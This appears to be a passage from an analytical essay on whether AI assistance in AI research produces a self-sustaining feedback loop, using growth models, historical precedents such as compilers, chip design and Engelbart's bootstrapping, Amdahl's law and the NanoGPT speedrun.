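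The loop may be stronger than this suggests, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of capability on research is probably growing. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the first eight of the 16 points had raised research effort by a factor of only 1.2, and the last eight had supplied the rest of the 4x, the recent rate would be about 15% per point, which is right at the threshold.

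The return to research matters just as much. The value of 1 assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year that covers all of model development, including training after a model's main run. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to around 7% per ECI point, so the 4x figure would put the loop above the threshold. But if the surge in AI labour means that research effort has grown much more than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

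The biggest doubt about the last link is whether better algorithms can substitute for training compute at all scales. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5x a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5x for small ones. Some improvements may therefore help only when a company also trains bigger models. In the extreme case, better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available training compute, and the loop stalls until the company buys more chips. If companies could not expand their compute, they might look for algorithms that suit smaller runs, which they have had little reason to do so far.

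The calibration leaves out two other loops. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. METR's tests suggest that extra AI labour did not yet add much. When its agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt. The revenue loop is slower because data centres take time to build.

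Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the productivity gains had not reached the threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it. That conclusion seems fair, given that plausible changes to a single number in the calculation can move the loop gain from 0.1 to above 1.

### What a loop below the threshold does

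A loop gain below 1 can still make a large and lasting difference. When outside inputs grow steadily, software efficiency settles at a growth rate of

$$g_A = \frac{r\, g_H}{1-L}$$

where $g_H$ is the growth rate of $H$. Without feedback, $L$ is zero and the rate is just $r\,g_H$. The loop multiplies it by $1/(1-L)$. The table applies this to different rises in research effort over the same 16 ECI points. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it holds training compute fixed, with a return to research of 1.

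| Research effort after 16 ECI points | Loop gain | Long-run software progress, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 0.1 | 1.1x |
| 2x | 0.28 | 1.4x |
| 4x | 0.56 | 2.3x |
| 8x | 0.84 | 6.4x |
| 11.7x | 1 | no steady pace |

Even if the 4x figure is accurate, the loop would roughly double the pace of software progress and keep it there, whereas a one-time doubling would mostly fade within a year. The gain in pace also rises steeply as the loop gain nears the threshold, so an error in the loop gain matters far more at 0.8 than at 0.2.

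The faster pace depends on the outside inputs continuing to grow. In the model, if hiring and experiment compute stopped growing once progress had reached 2.3x, the pace would drop to about 1.1x within a year and keep falling.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes a similar pattern for a whole economy. New ideas raise output, some of that output pays for more equipment, and the equipment helps with research. If AI increases equipment's contribution to research, the economy grows permanently faster, but its growth rate settles at a multiple of the population growth rate. If the population stops growing, the same formula gives no long-run growth.

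Even weak feedback can add up over long periods. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, simulated AI development with and without a feedback loop that always stayed below the threshold. In the simulation, the loop cut the time to broad competence from 24 years to about 21, and the time to a far more advanced level from 96 years to about 74. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to make a forecast.

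### How high the return to research is

If AI did all the research, and doubling software efficiency were equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers, a 1% rise in software efficiency would raise research effort by 1%. The loop gain would then equal the return to research, $r$, which is why much of the debate about runaway progress has been about whether $r$ is above 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a small example to show when progress speeds up and when it slows down. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing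 down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers need a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, which corresponds to an $r$ above 1.

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI does all the work by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of people working on it. Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software, and Forethought collects the results:

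| Field | Estimated return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Of these, image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI. Forethought raises the estimate because the data miss improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, and software advances that can give a model abilities no earlier model had, regardless of cost. Each might double $r$, for a best guess of about 1 to 4.

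It then lowers the range to about 0.5 to 2 to account for compute. The historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers may have been picking the easy ideas that became available at each new scale. With fixed compute, they would run out of these sooner. Smaller experiments and more efficient algorithms could make up for some of this, but nobody knows how much.

Later estimates have not settled the matter. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill with central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and uncertainty ranges that together span 0.4 to 3.2. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if the central values held after full automation and nothing else limited progress. They also warn that rapid compute growth probably biases such estimates upwards. Forethought's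 *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the chance that the software loop alone would drive accelerating progress at about 50%.

The data may be too poor to support a firmer conclusion. Erdil and colleagues point out that the estimated return depends on who counts as a researcher. For computer chess, that could be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrow group often grows much faster in a young field, so counting only that group makes the return look lower. They also found that, in many cases, no measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect.

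These estimates describe research done entirely by AI, so they overstate today's loop gain. In the calibration based on the 4x figure, a 1% rise in software efficiency raises research effort by about 0.56%. Multiplying this by returns of 1.2 to 1.9 gives a loop gain between about 0.7 and 1.1, so if the 4x figure is real, the loop gain could be above or below the threshold of 1. With Greenblatt's lower guess for the uplift, the same returns give a loop gain below 0.2.

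### How delay limits the speed of the loop

An improvement raises research effort only after a company has tested it, trained a new model with it and given that model to its researchers. Chan and colleagues note that the main training run alone can take three months or more.

Burtsev includes this delay in a model like those used for the spread of disease. Its central quantity is a reproduction number, which measures how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity relative to how quickly research gets harder. The number includes only the part of an improvement that passes testing and goes into the next AI model. As with loop gain, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1 and die away when it is below 1.

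In this model, the delay limits how quickly anyone would notice which side of the threshold a system is on, but doesn't affect which side that is. With a reproduction number of 1.05 and a delay of six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most about 10% a year, however many people and computers a company adds, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and the same delay, the effect could grow to as much as 2.25 times its size each year. Extra staff and compute can also produce rapid progress without changing the reproduction number, so Burtsev concludes that fast growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

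Delay also rules out forecasts of infinite progress in a finite time. In the accelerating version of the example with AI researchers and papers, the doublings get shorter so quickly that software efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can happen only if the time needed to go around the loop shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each trip takes some minimum time, only a limited number fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so efficiency stays finite. Progress can still be faster than exponential.

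Measurements at a single company can also miss part of the loop. Suppose two companies each have an internal loop gain of 0.6, and each gets a further gain of 0.5 from the other's improvements, through published research or shared tools. Neither would sustain acceleration alone, but their combined loop gain is 1.1. Burtsev shows that a field can cross the threshold this way even if every company in it stays below.

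### One speedup, several possible loop gains

The next table compares the one-time doubling of research effort with two feedback loops that start with no uplift. It shows software progress relative to the old pace of a tripling per year. It assumes that $\lambda$ and $\beta$ equal 1, that outside inputs triple every year, and that there is no delay.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Long run |
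|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time doubling | 2.0x | 1.2x | 1.06x | 1.02x | 1x |
| Loop gain of 0.28 | 1x | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Loop gain of 0.56 | 1x | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.2x | 2.3x |

After one year, the one-time doubling and the weaker loop both show a speedup of 1.2x, although the speedup from the doubling is fading while the loop's is still growing. A measured speedup of 2x is even more ambiguous. It could come from a one-time gain on its first day, a loop gain of 0.56 after two years, or a loop gain of 1.2 after about six months, which would go on to produce much higher speeds. It could also occur without feedback if outside inputs had been growing ninefold a year instead of threefold.

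Very large speedups are ambiguous too. Forethought considers a case in which AI takes over all the research, and software efficiency initially doubles every month, about six times as fast as its estimate of the pace in early 2025. With a return to research of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Software efficiency still improves about 30-fold in the first year, and then progress slows.

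A single measurement of a speedup is therefore not enough to determine the loop gain. A series of measurements is more informative, provided there is also a record of how quickly staff and compute grew over the same period. Burtsev suggests checking whether each improvement in AI's research ability has become more effective at producing the next.

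## Earlier tools that helped to improve themselves

People used tools to make better tools long before AI began helping with AI research. For decades, programmers have used compilers to build better compilers, and engineers have designed new chips on computers that run on older ones. In the 1960s, one laboratory centred its research plan on building tools for its own toolmaking. None of these feedback loops led to runaway progress. That is reassuring about AI if such loops always die out, but much less so if these particular ones were weak or slow.

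### Compilers that compile themselves

A compiler translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can carry out. An optimizing compiler also looks for instructions that do the same job faster, such as ones that calculate a value once and store it instead of recalculating it each time. A compiler is a program too, so its developers can write it in the language it translates and then use it to compile itself.

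Suppose programmers write a new optimizing compiler and first translate it with an old compiler that does not optimize. The result, version 1, applies all the new optimization rules but runs slowly, because the old compiler produced its instructions. Version 1 then compiles the same source code to produce version 2, which applies the same rules but runs faster. If version 2 compiles the source code again, the result, version 3, is identical to version 2, because versions 1 and 2 apply the same rules to the same source code. GCC's developers use this to check their widely used free compiler, since a difference between the second and third versions means something has gone wrong.

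When a compiler compiles itself, the gain stops after one round (a loop gain of zero) because the faster compiler finishes sooner but produces the same instructions. Better instructions would require better rules, which come from programmers.

A different kind of compiler could gain more than once. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprinted a series of blog posts from 2008 in which they argued about whether an AI could rapidly improve itself. Robin Hanson is an economist and Eliezer Yudkowsky is a theorist of AI risk. Yudkowsky imagined a compiler that searches for improvements until it runs out of time. If its first pass makes it 20% faster, it can search 20% more in the same time on the next pass. Assuming, unrealistically, that more searching always brings proportionally more improvement, each pass adds a fifth of what the previous one added:

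$$20\% + 4\% + 0.8\% + \dots = \frac{20\%}{1-0.2} = 25\%$$

This compiler has real feedback, with a loop gain of 0.2, but the feedback only turns a 20% improvement into a 25% one.

Both kinds of compiler have fixed rules, but in the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could rewrite its own rules. It had rules of thumb for solving problems and other rules for inventing new rules and revising existing ones, including themselves. For example, it started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and devised another to investigate cases close to the extremes. EURISKO designed fleets for a war game called Traveller and became champion without having played a human before.

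EURISKO's improvements led to too few further improvements, and the process stalled even though Lenat helped weed out rules. Yudkowsky thinks this happened because EURISKO changed its rules either blindly or by following simple procedures, so it was poor at finding good changes. If he is right, a program with access to its own workings must also be good at research to keep improving.

### Chips designed on older chips

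Chip designers use software to place transistors and wires, and to simulate a circuit before a factory makes it. Better chips run this software faster, which should help engineers design the next generation. Yet chip density, the quantity that Moore's law describes, grew at a fairly steady rate for decades.

Maintaining that steady rate required more and more people. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings. If chip density doubled every two years, it doubled about 22 times over roughly 45 years, or about five times for each doubling of research effort.

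That ratio alone does not show how strong the feedback was. In the growth model, long-run growth equals the growth of outside inputs multiplied by $r/(1-L)$, where $r$ is the return to research and $L$ the loop gain. For chips, with researchers as the outside input,

$$\frac{r}{1-L} \approx \frac{22}{4.2} \approx 5$$

A return to research of 5 with no feedback would fit, but so would a return of 2.5 with a loop gain of 0.5. Choosing between them would require knowing how much the designers gained from better computers.

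Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, suggested thinking about this by imagining that a process receives a windfall of whatever it produces, and asking whether it would speed up. A windfall of $10,000 will raise the later earnings of someone who invests half of any money they come across, but not of someone who buys $100 of bonds a year no matter what. Yudkowsky then imagined giving engineers at Intel, the chipmaker, computers from ten years in the future, in sealed boxes so that they could not copy the designs. He guessed that the next doubling would take them perhaps 17 months instead of 18, and that with computers from ten years in the past it might take 19.

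At one doubling every 18 months, computers from ten years ahead would be about 100 times as powerful. If a 100-fold improvement makes progress only 6% faster, then a 1% improvement makes it about 0.012% faster. Combining this with the ratio of 5, and assuming that twice the research effort doubles the pace, gives a loop gain of about 0.06. This estimate depends on a guess by Yudkowsky, who did not work at Intel and invited corrections from people who did. But even if he was far off and the future computers would have cut the doubling time to 12 months, the loop gain would have been about 0.3, still well below the threshold.

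A commenter objected that engineers could not have designed modern chips on computers from 1998, which were too slow to simulate so many transistors. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would have linked many old computers together, at a cost still small compared with its income. Neither offered figures from a chipmaker.

The commenter may well have been right, but designers' dependence on computers doesn't show how much they would gain from better ones. They could be unable to work without computers and still gain little from faster ones, once their computers are fast enough and other work holds them up. The strength of the feedback depends on how much an improvement helps. Similarly, AI researchers' reliance on coding agents would not prove that better agents will speed them up much more.

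To illustrate a strong loop, Yudkowsky imagined that the engineers and the rest of the economy were software running on the chips the engineers designed. Whenever chip speed doubled, everyone would think and work twice as fast. The first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and so on, so chip speed would become infinite after three years if physics allowed it. He stressed that this was not a forecast.

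The scenario also assumes that robots and factory equipment speed up as much as the engineers do. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 12 months of design work and six months of manufacturing, and that only the design work speeds up. The table shows how long each doubling would take with these made-up numbers.

| Doubling | Everything speeds up | Only design speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 months | 18 months |
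| Second | 9 months | 12 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Fourth | 2.3 months | 7.5 months |
| Fifth | 1.1 months | 6.8 months |
| Eventually | close to zero | 6 months |

If manufacturing always takes six months, progress can never become more than three times as fast, however quickly the engineers think. In the real chip loop, faster computers probably did little to speed up the engineers, and each new generation had to wait for factories that can take years to build.

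### Engelbart's plan to build tools for building tools

Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, set out to create a feedback loop. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, and its research plan included what he called a "basic regenerative feature". He expected one improvement to set off a chain of others. He later explained that his laboratory would develop better ways of working with computers and could then use those methods to become more efficient. He called this bootstrapping.

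In 1968 Douglas Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email, long before these were widely used. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

In 2008, Hanson used Engelbart as a test case for tools that improve one another. He first described an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use each of its tools to improve the others, keeping the best versions for itself until it can outcompete most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He then argued that Engelbart had come closer to such a plan than anyone else he knew of. Engelbart understood early on that computers were unusually good at improving one another, knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for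 years. Even so, the tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson asked why, if the UberTool plan is unreasonable, it is reasonable to worry that a small team of AIs could improve themselves and take over the world.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had affected too little of the work that mattered. A word processor speeds up typing and editing, but most of the effort in writing goes into finding good ideas and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the work tenfold, an expected improvement of 20% would really be 2%. Inventing better computers depends even more on ideas, so still less of the improvement would have fed back into the next tool.

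The team was also tiny compared with the computer industry it depended on. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its productivity speeds up that progress by just 0.5%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that computer mice were eventually adopted worldwide, but they spread slowly through the whole economy and became part of its ordinary growth.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that Engelbart's loop was weak, but they disagreed about why. Hanson doubted that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern tools, and Yudkowsky's similar test for Intel gave the same result. Hanson thought that useful tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he saw no reason why a team of AIs would be exempt. Yudkowsky thought the loop was weak because people still had to do the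 hard thinking, which an AI could take over. He imagined a mouse that raised Engelbart's IQ by one point with every click, which would have made him better at inventing the next tool and might have led to a very different outcome.

They also argued about the word "recursive". Hanson pointed out that a loop in which each part helps the next need not speed up growth. Yudkowsky answered that the useful question is whether more computing power would speed up a company like Intel tremendously or only slightly. Hanson replied that he did not know where to draw that line, and that Yudkowsky's model was too stark because it left out features that even the simplest economic growth models include. The growth model that Cunningham and colleagues use for AI partly answers both complaints, because it includes the growing difficulty of research and draws the line at a loop gain of 1.

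While the number of researchers and the amount of compute are still growing, a loop gain below 1 gives steady progress, as it did in the chip industry for decades. This weakens Yudkowsky's own position, too. He expected an AI that improves itself to either stall or explode, because only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would give anything in between. That may still hold for an AI that does all its own research.

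Engelbart's project seems a fair precedent for AI that helps researchers with the easier parts of their work, but a poor one for AI that does the difficult parts. It is only one case, and because the team lost its funding, it is hard to know how much the team could have achieved with its tools.

### The argument for continuity

These precedents support an argument that a modest speedup from AI, such as 1.5x or 2x, is ordinary. The argument has three premises: past tools also helped to improve themselves, progress stayed steady anyway, and AI assistance today resembles those tools. People who doubt that AI progress will run away tend to defend only one or two of these premises, and some who accept the first reject the conclusion.

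In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that AI research has for years produced tools that speed up further AI research. He points to the machine learning framework Theano and to software that chooses a model's training settings. Testing every combination of settings could take thousands of full training runs, and smarter search methods often cut the computation tenfold or more. Many of these tools are AI systems that benefit from the research they speed up. This feedback passes through many separate tools directed by people, rather than through one AI that rewrites itself.

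This is convincing as a description, but Drexler does not conclude that the speedup will stay modest. He writes that removing one bottleneck brings only gradual change, whereas removing all of them would bring a revolution, and he thinks research tasks will eventually be fully automated. The first premise is therefore true but gives the argument little support, since a self-compiling compiler and an AI that runs an entire laboratory both help to improve themselves, with very different results.

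The second premise, that progress stayed steady, has exceptions. Hanson counted at most three cases in which a burst of mutual improvement among tools substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. Elsewhere in the debate, he treated the arrival of humans, farming and industry as shifts to faster growth. Such shifts are very rare given how many tools people have invented.

The more serious problem is that a weak loop should produce steady progress. Someone who believes that a loop gain above 1 leads to runaway progress would also have predicted decades of steady growth from a chip industry with a loop gain of 0.06, so the history of chips is little evidence against that belief. Stronger evidence would be a tool that did most of the work of improving itself, quickly and without waiting for factories, while progress stayed steady. The compilers, the chips and Engelbart's tools don't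 meet that description.

Steady progress can also be very fast. Chips became about four million times as dense over twenty-two doublings, so AI could change a great deal even if it follows the same pattern.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expected a lot of progress from AI but no obvious acceleration, for reasons that do not depend on a comparison with older tools. In *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he argued that AI would make research easier and faster, but that progress depended too heavily on growing computing power to become a self-sustaining loop. He also thought that much of AI research consists of examining data and building intuitions, which is harder to automate than coding.

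That forecast now looks wrong, since METR estimated in October 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. His point about computing power has held up better. If better algorithms help only on ever larger training runs, the AI loop can go no faster than new chips and data centres are built, much as factory construction limited the chip loop. But if they also help on a fixed supply of chips, the chip industry is a poor precedent.

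In September, the futurist Ramez Naam used measurements of AI itself to estimate that the AI loop would have to be about five to ten times as strong to sustain itself (Naam 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*). If Naam's measure of strength is equivalent to the loop gain, the gain is 0.1 to 0.2, which would make long-run progress about 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as with no feedback. The AI loop would then be only about two to three times as strong as the chip loop implied by Yudkowsky's guess. The 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported gives a loop gain of 0.56, more than nine times that of chips.

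Naam's argument does not rest on past loops, so their weakness does not undermine it. The argument is limited, however, because it describes the loop as it was in 2026, and the loop may get stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Naam expects AI to progress extremely quickly compared with almost any other technology, calls for better data, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

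The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the premise that AI resembles earlier tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Their main claim is that a new capability changes society only once people put it to use, which takes time because they have to build products, change their habits and reform institutions. They do not predict that AI's capabilities will stop growing.

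In an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan says that self-improving AI would not be an exception to such patterns. But slow adoption is compatible with very fast research. An AI company could double its research speed several times while hospitals and courts were still learning to use older models. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually. The objection seems right on the narrower question of research speed.

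Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because some of the bottlenecks to building powerful AI lie outside the AI, where a better technical design cannot remove them. In the chip example, manufacturing limits progress in this way. Their argument is a good reason to expect a limit on the pace of progress, but not to think the limit is low. If manufacturing took one month out of 18 instead of six, progress could become up to 18 times as fast.

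AI's resemblance to earlier tools also depends on how much of the researchers' own work it can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend towards AI that can design and develop its own successor, though the company says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. No compiler or chip-design program came close to designing and developing its own successor, and even with Engelbart's tools, he and his team still did the inventing.

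## What AI does in research that earlier tools did not

Some argue that AI differs in kind from earlier tools because it replaces some of the researchers' own thinking, whereas GPUs replaced slower hardware. Each new model can do a larger share of research tasks than the one before, and researchers use it to help build the next. If all of this holds, a speedup of 1.5x or 2x is part of a rising trend, and much larger speedups could follow.

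### Four cases that test the argument

The claim about thinking does not separate AI from earlier tools very well. Frameworks took over the work of deriving gradients, which was also intellectual. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist, writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, while his computer does it in a minute. Economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up nearly as much, because that calculation was only one part of their work and computers did not take over the rest.

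The argument therefore depends more on whether the tool keeps taking over new tasks and whether research improves the tool. Four cases help separate these conditions.

Code autocompletion suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. It runs on a language model, so AI research improves it. But even perfect autocompletion saves only the time spent typing and looking things up, since the programmer has already decided what to write. If those chores took a tenth of researchers' time, eliminating them would make their work at most about 1.1 times as fast. Frameworks have much the same limit.

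If a coding agent could instantly and flawlessly write any program a researcher described, but never improved, it would take over far more thinking than autocompletion does and might double the pace of research. But that would be a one-time gain, like the switch to GPUs.

Companies often double their staff without setting off runaway progress, even though this adds every kind of thinking that research needs, including judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, or doubled every eight to twelve months. A discovery about training language models does not make the people who found it more capable. Better models may bring in money for hiring, but that money can also buy more GPUs.

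The remaining case is an agent that designs experiments, runs them and uses the results to choose the next ones. Neither a GPU nor a framework does this. If each new model does it better, the agent meets all the conditions.

| Case | Takes over thinking | Takes over more tasks with each model | AI research improves it | Closest earlier tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code autocompletion | A little | Hardly | Yes | A framework |
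| Perfect coding agent that never improves | A lot | No | No | The switch to GPUs |
| Twice the staff | All kinds | No | No | Buying more GPUs |
| Agent that designs and runs experiments | A lot | Yes, if new models do it better | Yes | None |

The size of the speedup would not distinguish these cases, because an early version of the experimenting agent might speed up research by only 1.1x, much less than the perfect coding agent would.

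Some evidence suggests that AI can do a growing share of work in general. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI systems can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animations. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. These are not AI research projects, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI's role in research.

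AI could also take over more and more of today's tasks without people running out of work, because new tools create new tasks. Jones gives the example of particle physics, where computers transformed important parts of the research but people still do much of it. AI researchers might similarly spend the time they save checking their agents' work.

### Assisting researchers and replacing them

AI can speed up a company's research without doing whole projects alone, although much of the debate is about AI that does. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists tasks AI could do that would shorten the time between having an idea and seeing whether it works. They include turning loose instructions into code, launching experiments and fixing minor failures, looking for suspicious logic, and alerting researchers when a run goes wrong.

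Such jobs are relatively easy to train for, because companies can record how their own staff do them and can often check the result. Research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying, is harder to train, because evidence of whether an idea was good is rare and comes long after the idea. A company's research could therefore speed up considerably while its models still failed at independent research, and tests of independent research would not detect the speedup.

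That seems right about the near term, and it suggests why the gains from AI assistance alone might level off. The researcher's own work, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results, takes as long as before, so it becomes a larger share of the total time as everything else gets faster.

### When half the work becomes instant

Suppose a project takes five days of writing code and five days of deciding what to test and interpreting the results, and each step must finish before the next begins. If AI makes the coding instant, the project takes five days instead of ten, a 2x speedup, and further improvement in AI coding can't shorten it. Most of that gain comes early, since coding ten times as fast would already cut the project to 5.5 days, a 1.8x speedup.

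In general, if AI makes a share $f$ of the work $k$ times as fast, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up. The table shows four ways to get the same 2x speedup.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | How much faster that share goes | Speedup of the whole | Ceiling if the share stays the same |
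|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Instant | 2x | 2x |
| 75% | 3x | 2x | 4x |
| 90% | 2.25x | 2x | 10x |
| 100% | 2x | 2x | None |

A 2x speedup can therefore be the ceiling of a partial tool or a stage on the way to full automation. Each equal increase in the share of work done instantly also raises the ceiling by more than the one before. Going from 50% to 60% lifts it from 2x to 2.5x, while going from 80% to 90% lifts it from 5x to 10x. A steady rise in the share of tasks that AI can do might look unimpressive for years and then produce a large acceleration.

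### Jones's model of research tasks

Jones states the bottleneck objection most clearly, using a more general model. In it, research consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The pace of progress is an average of the output on all of them, and the type of average determines how strong the bottlenecks are. A huge gain on one task greatly raises an ordinary average, but the slowest tasks limit a harmonic average, the type in Amdahl's law. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one output grows without limit, the harmonic average never exceeds 2.

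Jones thinks the harmonic average is a reasonable guess for a typical field. It matches the median estimate from an earlier study he co-wrote, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But that study compared research teams with different people, so it may not apply to machines.

His model gives higher ceilings than Amdahl's law because once coding costs nothing, a company can spend its coding budget on the rest of the work. If coding took half the budget, the ceiling would be 4x instead of 2x. The model probably overstates the ceiling for the ten-day project, since two people cannot interpret a result in half the time one person needs.

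A GPU makes machines better at tasks they already do, while AI can also move tasks from people to machines. In the model, Jones assumes that about a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs. With a harmonic average, making all of those inputs infinitely productive would speed up progress by at most 2.25x, because the human tasks would remain. If machines also took over a quarter of the human tasks, the ceiling would rise to 4x. If they took over 90%, it would be 225x.

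A machine-learning framework automated a few tasks, such as deriving gradients, but did not go on to automate more. If each new AI model automates more tasks, the maximum possible speedup keeps rising. Jones reaches a similar conclusion about tenfold acceleration. It would be impossible until machines took over about half of the tasks humans do, however well they performed the tasks they already had. Beyond that point, automating more tasks greatly reduces how good the machines need to be.

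AI cannot take over everything that limits AI research, though. Even a very capable agent has to wait for a training run to finish. If only half of the non-labour inputs become infinitely productive, Jones's ceiling drops from 2.25x to 1.44x. AI research involves a lot of both thinking and experiments. Jones expects enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics, and modest gains in fields that depend on experiments.

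How much this matters depends on which average fits AI research. Greenblatt's equation for software progress uses a geometric average, which has no ceiling, and under it a 40x gain in computing speed made software progress 5.3 times as fast. Jones's harmonic version, with the same 45% weight on compute, would give 2.6x, and infinite computing speed would give only 3.3x. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour and experiment compute substitute for each other at AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

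The bottleneck objection is strong against the inference that research will go ten times as fast because an agent writes code ten times as fast. It is weaker against the claim that AI will also take over the remaining tasks. Assessing that claim requires evidence about what kinds of research AI can do.

### Tooling and research in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, always on eight GPUs of the same type. Every record comes with its code and usually an explanation, so readers can see what kind of work produced the progress. In an April 2026 study, METR examined all 77 records set since May 2024. The 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup.

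METR used an AI agent to help sort the records by how obvious each idea was. Upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch counted as shallow, and adapting a known method in a way that takes expertise counted as moderate. Shallow and moderate contributions accounted for about 21x of the 31x speedup. The gains multiply, so the deeper ideas contributed roughly another 1.5x. One contributor got a 30% speedup essentially by switching to FlexAttention, a new PyTorch feature at the time.

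METR also sorted the records by where the ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library with little change | 6.7x |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6x |

Most of this progress came from work that many people would call engineering, so an AI that could do only shallow work might still speed up a project like this one a great deal. Dismissing such work as mere tooling would be a mistake, because when a contributor adopts a new library feature, the better tooling is itself research progress.

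But the shallow work depended on deep work that others had already done. FlexAttention is sophisticated software, even though switching to it was easy. The early contributors mostly updated an old training script with published research. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that an invented improvement took about eight times as much effort as an imported one for the same gain. An AI that only imported ideas would speed up the catching-up phase and then have less and less to import.

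Ideas from the contest also become tools. Its best-known invention is Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, which cut the training time by 21%. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that the developers of at least two large Chinese models later used Muon and that it is now part of PyTorch. A researcher who switches to Muon today is making a shallow change based on a breakthrough from 2024. The line between tooling and research therefore moves over time, which makes it a poor way to distinguish AI from earlier tools. Asking whether AI or people supply the new ideas is more useful.

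By March 2026, four records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of them as deep, though one agent found that the code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. Nobody knows how much the people guided the agents or how many attempts failed. The contest also uses a tiny model, and some of its tricks may not work on large ones.

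### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own models

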